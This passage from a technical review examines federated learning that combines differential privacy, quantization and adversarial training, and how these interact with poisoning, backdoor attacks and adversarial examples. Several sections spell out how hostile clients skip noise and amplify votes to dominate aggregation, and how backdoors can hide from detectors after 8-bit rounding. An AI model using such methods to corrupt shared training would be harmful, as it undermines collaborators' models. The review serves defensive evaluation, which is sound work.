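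On a two-class version of MNIST with 200 clients, Xie and colleagues could certify against at most about four attackers. They reached that number at ε ≈ 0.63, where clean accuracy was 97%. For telling aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, the best ε was about 0.15. Uneven data reduced the number of attackers they could certify against, because the models became less confident. A poor choice of clipping method also reduced it, even at the same ε.

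Estimating the average confidences took 1,000 separately trained models. Each one uses the private data again, so simple addition gives a total privacy loss of 1,000 × 0.63 = 630. A federation keeps its privacy guarantee if it trains and releases only one model, but it cannot compute the certificate from one model, and training a thousand removes nearly all of its privacy.

They also bounded the attacker's expected loss, which is high when the attack fails. Ignoring δ, each extra hostile client can reduce this loss by a factor of at most e^ε, so four clients at ε = 0.5 can cut it by up to 86%. In the experiments, stronger privacy always improved this bound, because the bound does not require the model to be confident or even accurate.

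*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to derive robustness guarantees against backdoor attacks. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on federations that use differential privacy.

### A private scheme that was easier to attack

*Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Kerkouche, Ács and Castelluccia, 2020) combines privacy with heavy quantization and gets the opposite result. In its basic scheme, each client sends only the sign of every entry in its update. The server takes a majority vote and moves each weight by a small fixed amount in the winning direction. This rounding is biased, since changes of 0.001 and 0.5 both become +1, but it cuts uploads by a factor of 32 and gives every client one vote per weight.

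With the vote, the model reached 98% accuracy on MNIST even when 20% of clients sent random updates, whereas ordinary federated averaging failed with a single such client. When Kerkouche and colleagues added client-level differential privacy, most of this resistance disappeared. The table gives accuracy on the one class that a backdoor attack targeted, so higher is better. The private results were the same at ε = 1, 2 and 4.

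| Hostile clients | MNIST: votes only | MNIST: votes with privacy | Fashion-MNIST: votes only | Fashion-MNIST: votes with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 20% | 95% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks on general accuracy were even more damaging. The private version failed to converge when only 1% of the selected clients were hostile.

They suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between differential privacy and robustness, but the way they added the noise explains much of the result. Each honest client added a share of the noise to its votes and encrypted the noisy votes, so the server could read only the total over all clients. The hostile clients left out the noise and multiplied their votes by several thousand, and the server could not check that each vote was still +1 or −1.

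Encryption hid the attack, but the noise would do harm even without encryption. In this scheme, the noise on each total has a standard deviation of σ√n for a network with n weights. With a million weights, σ = 1 and 100 clients, the standard deviation is 1,000 for the total and 100 for each client's share. An upload in the thousands would be tens of standard deviations from anything an honest client would send, so a server that could read individual uploads would catch it easily. But that server would still have to accept uploads of up to about 400 to avoid rejecting honest ones, so a hostile client could cast about 400 votes instead of one.

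The private models' clean accuracy also suggests that the attackers had taken over the training. Without an attack, the private scheme reached 87% to 91% on MNIST. In one of the backdoor tests it reached 98% to 99%, probably because the attackers' amplified, noise-free updates dominated the vote. (That test left one digit out of the honest clients' data, which may have made the task slightly easier.)

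In Naseri and colleagues' central arrangement, the server avoids this problem by clipping each update before adding noise. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in whether anyone checks the hostile client's upload.

### Looking for outliers in noisy updates

Many defences compare the clients' updates and discard those far from the rest. Li and colleagues note that this catches crude attacks because their updates are unavoidably distant from the honest ones. Noise added by the clients undermines this comparison.

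Suppose honest updates are a distance of about 1 apart and a hostile one is 5 away from them, which makes it an obvious outlier. Then every honest client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of a million weights. The noise in one upload has a length of about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, so two honest uploads are now about 14 apart. If the hostile client adds no noise, its upload is only about 11 from each honest one. A rule that ranks updates by how close they are to the others would now rank the attacker's above the honest ones.

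Large networks are especially difficult because the length of DP-SGD's noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. To keep the noise at the same length, a network with 100 times as many weights needs batches ten times as large. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) asked early on whether differential privacy can be combined with protection against "Byzantine" clients, which may send anything at all. Stephan's EPFL thesis, *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2025), concludes that combining the two may become prohibitively difficult as models grow. Even fairly small models lost noticeable accuracy unless clients used more resources, such as larger batches.

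Better engineering cannot completely remove the conflict between privacy and robustness. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error of distributed algorithms that are both differentially private and robust to hostile clients.

Stephan therefore also tries a different kind of privacy, using a system called SABLE that encrypts the clients' gradients and runs the robust aggregation on the encrypted values. Encryption then no longer shields the attacker as it did in Kerkouche and colleagues' scheme. SABLE can match the accuracy of non-private training on standard tasks, but the aggregation takes a lot of computation. It hides the gradients from the server but does not limit what the finished model reveals, so it cannot replace differential privacy if outsiders will see the model. Stephan also found that clipping with a limit that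 adapts to the updates improved robustness considerably, especially with uneven data. This fits Naseri and colleagues' results, in which clipping alone stopped most of the backdoors.

### One random bit per weight

Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, try to get privacy, robustness and small uploads from a single step. Their method, PRoBit+, gets its privacy from random rounding, like some of the schemes described earlier, and needs no added noise. If a client's change to some weight is u, and b is a public limit on such changes, the client sends +1 with probability (b + u) / (2b) and −1 otherwise. If N of the M clients send +1, the server changes the weight by

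b · (2N − M) / M

With b = 0.01 and a change of 0.004, each client sends +1 with probability 70% and −1 otherwise. If 35 of 50 clients send +1, about the expected number, the server recovers 0.01 × (35 − 15) / 50 = 0.004. A hostile client can only choose its own bit, so a hostile share β of the clients can shift the expected result by at most 2βb. If 10% of the clients are hostile, that limit is 0.002, half the honest change in this example.

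The limit b also controls privacy. A larger b brings the probabilities closer to 50%, which reveals less about the client's data but gives each attacker more influence. Lan and colleagues prove that a round is private at a given ε if b exceeds the largest honest change by at least (1 + 1/ε) · Δ, where Δ is the most that one example can alter the client's update, summed over all the weights. With their Δ of 0.0002, this margin is 0.0022 at ε = 0.1 and 0.02 at ε = 0.01. Accuracy held up at ε = 0.1 but dropped sharply at ε = 0.01.

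The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10% of them hostile. The geometric median is a robust average of full-precision updates and offers no privacy.

| Attack | PRoBit+ | PRoBit+, ε = 0.1 | Geometric median | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random updates | 57.7% | 56.7% | 63.1% | 14.5% |
| Reversed and enlarged updates | 51.1% | 49.9% | 64.2% | 37.8% |
| Updates that cancel the honest ones | 49.0% | 46.8% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
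| Copies of one honest update | 56.7% | 58.1% | 63.9% | 64.0% |

Differential privacy lowered accuracy by at most about two points, and PRoBit+ did much better than the other one-bit methods, most of which failed to train. But it scored 6 to 17 points below the geometric median. On Fashion-MNIST, under the attack that cancels honest updates, private PRoBit+ fell to 41% accuracy, compared with 76% for the geometric median.

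The overall privacy guarantee is also weaker than ε = 0.1, which covers only one of the 300 training rounds. Adding up the rounds gives a total of ε = 30, and a standard tighter formula gives about 11.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The value of Δ is also doubtful. It allows one example to change each of a ResNet-18's 11 million weights by only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on average after five passes of local training, and the algorithm has no clipping step to enforce that limit. If the true Δ is larger, the same privacy requires a larger b, which gives attackers more influence.

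### Backdoors and the rounded model

Quantizing the finished model causes a different problem, because developers no longer deploy the model they inspected. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five backdoor detection methods on models for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, before and after post-training quantization. The methods caught 20% of the cases at full precision and none at 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. With five methods and two datasets, 20% probably means two detections out of ten, so the drop is striking but rests on very few cases, and the detectors were poor even before quantization.

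At 4 bits, one method, Neural Cleanse, still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but missed it in the CIFAR-10 model. It is odd that a backdoor would be easier to detect in coarser 4-bit weights than in 8-bit weights. This may be because Neural Cleanse uses gradients to search for the smallest change that triggers a backdoor, and Pandey and Ye simulated the 4-bit weights in floating point, which preserves usable gradients. Their 8-bit models used real integer arithmetic. If so, Neural Cleanse failed at 8 bits for the same reason that ordinary PGD fails on some quantized networks.

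Earlier researchers, whose work Pandey and Ye review, showed that an attacker can also prepare a backdoor that works only after quantization. This is possible because rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, so the rounded network computes a different function from the network that passed the tests. A server that checks the global model during training and quantizes it after the last round could miss such a backdoor.

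The group bound covers this case because it applies to any set of models, including those that misbehave only when rounded, provided the rounding uses no further private data. With more than a few hostile clients, the bound is too loose to rely on, so developers have to test the rounded model with the same bit width, software and hardware as in deployment. They should also run backdoor detectors on the full-precision model, where the detectors work less badly, and investigate any inputs for which the two versions give different outputs.

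## What happened when all three were combined?

The 2022 study by Usynin and colleagues is still the most direct test of the full combination. It used differential privacy, quantization and adversarial training in one small federation. The mechanisms seemed compatible, but the effect of each depended on the attacker, and the paper's main text doesn't report robust accuracy for a model with all three. Later federated systems combine two of the mechanisms, sometimes with a defence against hostile clients, so they don't provide this measurement either.

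### Two clients, two tasks

Usynin and colleagues trained models to classify CIFAR-10 images and to predict pneumonia from children's chest X-rays. They split each dataset between two clients, one of them hostile, and combined the clients' models by federated averaging.

| Part of the design | Settings |
|---|---|
| Networks | ResNet-9 and the larger ResNet-18 |
| Privacy | DP-SGD at ε = 1.7, 3.4 or 7.0, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10 and 10⁻⁴ for X-rays |
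| Quantization | Post-training, 8 bits for weights and activations |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD and FAB at γ = 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255 for the iterated attacks |
| Adversarial images in training | 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the data |

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that moves it across the decision boundary. Some experiments used the adversarial images defensively, as training data to make the model more robust. In others, the hostile client used them to corrupt the training.

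Quantization shrank the ResNet-9 by 74.4% and the ResNet-18 by 76.6%, and clean accuracy stayed within one point of its original value. One of the paper's aims was to reduce communication, but quantization came after training, so it didn't shrink the uploads in each round. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, each upload would still take about 44 MB, while the final 8-bit model takes about 11 MB.

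Rounding the uploads as well could reduce robustness. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022) describes adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet across several machines. Sending 8-bit gradients in both directions lowered robust accuracy by around 4% with PGD training and 7% with FGSM training. In the studies described earlier, rounding a finished, adversarially trained network to 8 bits usually reduced robust accuracy much less.

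### Attacks on the finished model

Quantization made no significant difference against a white-box attacker. This agrees with later 8-bit tests, in which the quantized network stayed so close to the original that the same adversarial examples fooled both.

Against the transfer attacker, whose target had different weights, quantization appeared to help, raising accuracy under attack by up to 5% for the smaller network and up to 20% for the larger one. The paper gives these numbers while discussing private models, but the full 20% can't be assumed to apply to privacy and quantization together. According to the caption of the relevant figure, which shows the X-ray task with a ResNet-18 at ε = 7.0, quantization affected the private models less than the non-private ones. Very heavy noise can't be the reason, because ε = 7.0 was the weakest of the three privacy settings.

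The gain may come from a mismatch between the attacker's model and the target rather than from a safer decision boundary. Suppose an adversarial example makes the attacker's model score the correct class 0.05 below a wrong one, and rounding shifts the target's scores by 0.1 in favor of the correct class. The target then classifies the image correctly, although an attacker with access to the rounded model could easily find a change that fools it. If the correct class had been 2.0 below, the same shift would leave the image misclassified. Attacks between private models were unusually successful, as described below, so rounding may have had fewer small-margin errors to reverse.

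Two other results fit this explanation. Huckelberry and colleagues (2026) attacked models on microcontrollers using imitations of the target, and the attacks worked about as well on 8-bit models as on full-precision ones. In the medical federation in *Fed-Safe* (Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen, 2023), attacks on defended models succeeded two to four times as often on the attacker's own model as on the average client's. When the models were undefended, the two rates were similar.

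*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* offers a theory of this mismatch. If w_A are the attacker's weights, w_V the victim's and x′ the adversarial example, then

|L(w_A, x′, y) − L(w_V, x′, y)| ≤ ι · ‖w_A − w_V‖

where ι limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. An example that causes a high loss on one model must therefore do so on any model with nearly the same weights. The paper then bounds the distance between the weights by the difference in the two clients' class mixes, plus a term for the attacker's gradients. The result does not work in reverse, because models with very different weights can still make the same mistakes.

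Usynin and colleagues found that, in some cases, adversarial examples built on one private model fooled another private model of the same architecture almost every time, even though separate runs of DP-SGD add independent noise that pushes the weights apart. Examples built on non-private models did not reach that success rate. Boenisch and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in 2021. A hospital that publishes a private model may therefore protect its own patients' records while helping attackers fool another hospital's private model.

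When the attack came from a non-private model, the private target kept a robust accuracy of 30%, compared with 5% for the non-private target. These figures appear in a discussion of the X-ray task. If they come from that task, both are worse than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time with two equally common diagnoses and 33% with three.

The paper's general statements about privacy and transfer attacks are also hard to reconcile. One passage says private models are within 2% of the originals at every ε, while the conclusion describes DP-SGD as detrimental against transfer attackers. Neither statement is consistent with the 25-point advantage just described. The results probably differ because the attacker built the examples on different models, so a single "transfer accuracy" for a private model means little without knowing which model was used.

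### Adversarial training with and without privacy

Adversarial training improved robustness in every setting that Usynin and colleagues tried. It lowered the ResNet-18's overall accuracy by up to 13%, and by much less when they also trained the network with DP-SGD. The private model started from a lower accuracy, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that it ended up more accurate.

Using 20% adversarial images usually gave the most robustness, though no share was best in every setting. PGD was the best way to make these images for private training, but training took up to eight times as long as with FGSM. FAB was impractical because it made training 20 times slower and reduced accuracy to 20% in all settings.

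The method section describes generating an adversarial dataset and then training the models, so it is unclear whether this was adversarial training in the strict sense, where new examples are made against the current model. A network can learn a fixed set of altered images without learning to resist new ones. The long training times suggest that the images were regenerated during training, since making them once would add little to a long run. If the images were made with a non-private model trained on the same data, the stated privacy budget ε would not cover them.

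One of the main comparisons, for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.7, measures how much accuracy each model loses under a transfer attack, which favours models with low clean accuracy. Usynin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in accuracy made it hard to separate the factors affecting robustness.

### The hostile client

DP-SGD helped most clearly against the train-time attacker. Corrupted images seriously threatened non-private training on both datasets and both networks. Private training greatly reduced the damage, even when the attacker controlled 40% of the data. Usynin and colleagues attribute this to DP-SGD's limit on the influence of unusual examples, and recommend using it more widely for this reason.

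That explanation holds only if the corrupted examples are clipped. A hostile client that runs its own training could skip clipping, as in Naseri and colleagues' experiments. The result is therefore good evidence about poisoned data but weak evidence about clients that tamper with their updates.

Low accuracy may also have weakened the attack. The attacker took the wrong labels for the corrupted images from a model's predictions, so the attack depended on how well that model could tell the classes apart. If a private model already confuses cats and dogs, it sometimes labels an altered cat "cat", and training on that image does no harm. A fairer test would have the attacker use the same wrong labels against the private and non-private federations.

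### Which combinations did the study measure?

The next table lists the main results by the mechanisms that the text and captions identify.

| Result | DP-SGD | Adversarial training | 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and clean accuracy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transfer attacks, X-rays, ε = 7.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transfer attacks between private models, X-rays, ε = 1.7 | Yes | No | Not stated |
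| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10, ε = 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Train-time attacker, CIFAR-10, ε = 3.4 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

No row in the paper's results isolates the combination of all three methods. The paper calls DP-SGD and adversarial training "fully compatible with quantization techniques", but this only means that a developer can apply all three, and doesn't establish how robust the resulting model is. A reader would need the robust accuracy of a private, adversarially trained model before and after quantization, under the same attack, to see how quantization affects it.

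The attacks were also fairly weak by current standards. Usynin and colleagues call 8/255 a high limit, but it is the usual one for CIFAR-10, and ten steps is a short attack. Zizzo and colleagues' models, for example, were clearly less robust against a longer attack with random restarts. Usynin and colleagues repeated each attack ten times but averaged the results, even though an attacker with ten attempts needs only one to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of failing on any given image, the average failure rate would be 80%, but all ten attempts would fail on only about 11% of images (0.8¹⁰). Real attempts tend to succeed on the same images, so the true gap would be smaller.

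Two clients are also too few to represent most federations. When two updates disagree, a server can't tell from the updates alone which one is hostile, so defences that look for outliers don't work. If every client's noise has the same size, averaging 100 equally weighted clients also leaves only about one-seventh as much noise as averaging two. A larger federation might therefore lose less accuracy to privacy noise, but its data would probably be more uneven, which makes adversarial training harder.

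### Systems since 2022

Later systems cover other parts of the combination. Fed-Safe adds privacy noise and adversarial training to a federation of three clients with medical images. *Fed-DPRoC* (Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar, 2025) combines privacy noise, smaller updates and protection against hostile clients. *Spectre-Fed* (Ullah, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects intrusions in networks of connected devices.

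| System | Privacy noise | Compression | Adversarial training | Attack on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Safe | Yes | No | Yes | FGSM and PGD |
| Fed-DPRoC | Yes | Random projection of updates | No | None |
| Spectre-Fed | Yes, shrinking over time | No | Yes | FGSM at γ = 0.01 |

Spectre-Fed appears to have resolved the conflict. It was 99.72% accurate on clean data, 0.01% below the version without privacy, and 99.34% accurate under FGSM attack. With 20% of clients flipping labels, it reached 99.59%. A trimmed mean made this possible by discarding the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. Ullah and colleagues write that the system eliminates the usual "accuracy tax" of privacy and adversarial training.

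The tests are too easy to support that claim. FGSM takes a single step, and if the inputs run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.01 allows changes of only 1% of the range. The noise is also very small, starting at 0.0005 with a decay factor of 0.95. If 0.0005 is the multiplier σ, the largest permitted gradient is 2,000 times the noise, which gives almost no protection. If it is the noise itself, the clipping limit C would have to be about 0.0005 to give σ = 1, and C would have to shrink with the noise to keep it there. If the noise decays by 5% each round, it would be down to about 0.00004 after 50 rounds. Noise this small would explain why adding privacy reduced accuracy so little.

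Darzi and colleagues report that differential privacy made their models more robust. In Fed-Safe, the clients first train with differential privacy. The server then builds adversarial examples on the global model, retrains it on them, and adds separate Gaussian noise to each client's copy. With differential privacy, the average attack success rate fell from 12.2% to 9.6% on pathology slides and from 6.4% to 0.3% on brain scans.

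The table gives values of ε between 0.01 and 0.07, but these are almost certainly attack sizes, so the strength of the privacy guarantee is unknown. The success rate counts any image whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right, so a model that gives every scan the same label would score 0%, the best possible result. On the brain scans, the private model's rate stayed at about 0.3% while the attack grew sevenfold, and the non-private model's rate fell from 12.7% to 6.3% when the attack grew from 0.05 to 0.07. Larger attacks should succeed more often, so the attack may have relied on misleading gradients.

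*Securing federated learning* (Krishna and Anusha, 2026) summarizes a system that comes closer to a proper test. Chandu and others simulated 100 devices with uneven data and attacked their intrusion detector with ten-step PGD, an iterated attack. The detector was 85% to 89% accurate on clean data and 66% to 73% accurate under attack, and differential privacy at ε = 1.0 lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Krishna and Anusha mention neither quantization nor adversarial training in their summary of the system, and they do not say whether the attacked model was the private one. Another system in their review combines differential privacy, at a stated ε of 1.5, with pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. That system reduces communication by 23% to 27%. Krishna and Anusha conclude that evaluations covering privacy, robustness and overhead together remain limited.

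Other recent work tests combinations outside this question. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combines clipping and Gaussian noise with a trimmed mean, and identifies the noise levels and shares of hostile clients at which the combined defence breaks down. *A Comparative Study of Privacy-Preserving Techniques in Federated Learning* tests combinations of encryption, secure computation and noisy voting among models on malware detection. Every combination withstood the attacks tested, such as poisoning and backdoors, better than plain federated learning did. The comparison did not include adversarial inputs or quantization.

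### Can pairwise results predict the whole?

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* argues against assuming that three mechanisms will work well together because every pair does. It considers privacy, robustness, fairness, explanations of a model's decisions, and estimates of its uncertainty. For each of the ten pairs, it finds examples of each harming the other. It concludes that adding separate solutions one after another will not produce a trustworthy system, because later ones undermine earlier ones.

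The survey focuses by design on negative interactions, mostly with one standard technique per goal, and does not cover compression. It mostly documents conflicts within pairs, which does not show that three mechanisms can fail together when every pair succeeds. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the correct class leads by 1.0 on some image. An attack on the adversarially trained model removes 0.5 of that lead, privacy noise removes 0.35, and rounding removes 0.25. Any two leave the answer unchanged, since the largest pair removes 0.85. All three remove 1.1, so the model gets the image wrong.

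Xia and colleagues found that real effects in a federation don't simply add up either. In Fed-DPRoC, each client clips its gradients, adds noise and compresses the update with a random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations of them. The projection roughly preserves the distances between updates, so the server can still look for outliers. If it distorts distances by at most 10%, honest updates that were 1 apart end up at most 1.1 apart, and a hostile update at distance 5 stays at least 4.5 away.

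The experiments had 15 clients, three of them hostile. The next table gives accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with tenfold compression and Krum, a rule that selects an update close to its neighbours. The Min-Sum attack uses updates designed to look no more unusual than those from honest clients.

| Noise multiplier | Baseline | Label flipping | Min-Sum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 83.6% | 75.1% |
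| 1 (ε = 4.5) | 75.8% | 59.4% | 73.7% |

At low noise, label flipping lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Raising the noise lowered baseline accuracy by 8.2 points. Adding these losses predicts an accuracy of about 75% for label flipping at high noise, but the measured figure was 59.4%. The Min-Sum attack had the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy by 8.9 points at low noise and only 2.1 at high noise. A test of one attack could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about another. In another of the paper's tests, increasing compression from tenfold to fiftyfold lowered accuracy under label flipping from 61.2% to 57.3%. All these attacks take place during training, so the results show that interactions can be large, but not how large they would be for adversarial examples.

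Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) are more optimistic about pairwise checks in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. Their method, Def\Con, predicts whether existing defences will work together, without needing to train a model. It judges larger combinations by checking their pairs. For each pair, it checks whether the later defence might remove something the earlier one relies on or overwrite the earlier one's changes. For example, adversarial training suppresses some watermarks that use deliberate backdoors to prove ownership of a model. Def\Con's balanced accuracy, which gives successful and unsuccessful combinations equal weight, was 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones.

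A yes-or-no rule like this is hard to apply to quantization, which Def\Con does not cover. Rounding to 8 bits leaves the effects of adversarial training nearly intact, but a poorly chosen 3-bit grid destroys them. Compatibility between privacy and adversarial training is also a matter of degree. Duddu and colleagues found conflicting results in the literature on combining DP-SGD with adversarial training. One study reported worse generalization, while others found ways to combine them successfully. *SoK* proposes overfitting and memorization as the common causes of unintended interactions. That could explain why adversarial training exposes training data and DP-SGD protects it, but it is less helpful for explaining the effects of rounding errors.

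Measuring the missing interaction directly would take four adversarially trained models: one with no other mechanism, one with privacy, one with quantization and one with both. If R is robust accuracy under the same adapted attack, and the effects of privacy and quantization simply add up, then

R(both) = R(privacy) + R(quantization) − R(neither)

If robust accuracy is 50% with neither differential privacy nor quantization, 40% with privacy alone and 49% with quantization alone, adding the two losses gives a prediction of 39% for both together. A measured value of 30% would mean that the combination lowers robust accuracy by nine points more than the separate results suggest. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

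Software for such comparisons is improving. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) surveyed 11 existing libraries and found none suited to measuring how a defence against one risk affects other risks. Their library, *Amulet*, provides PGD, adversarial training, DP-SGD and membership inference through one interface. Quantization is not among its built-in defences, so a researcher would have to add it, along with an attack adapted to it and federated training.
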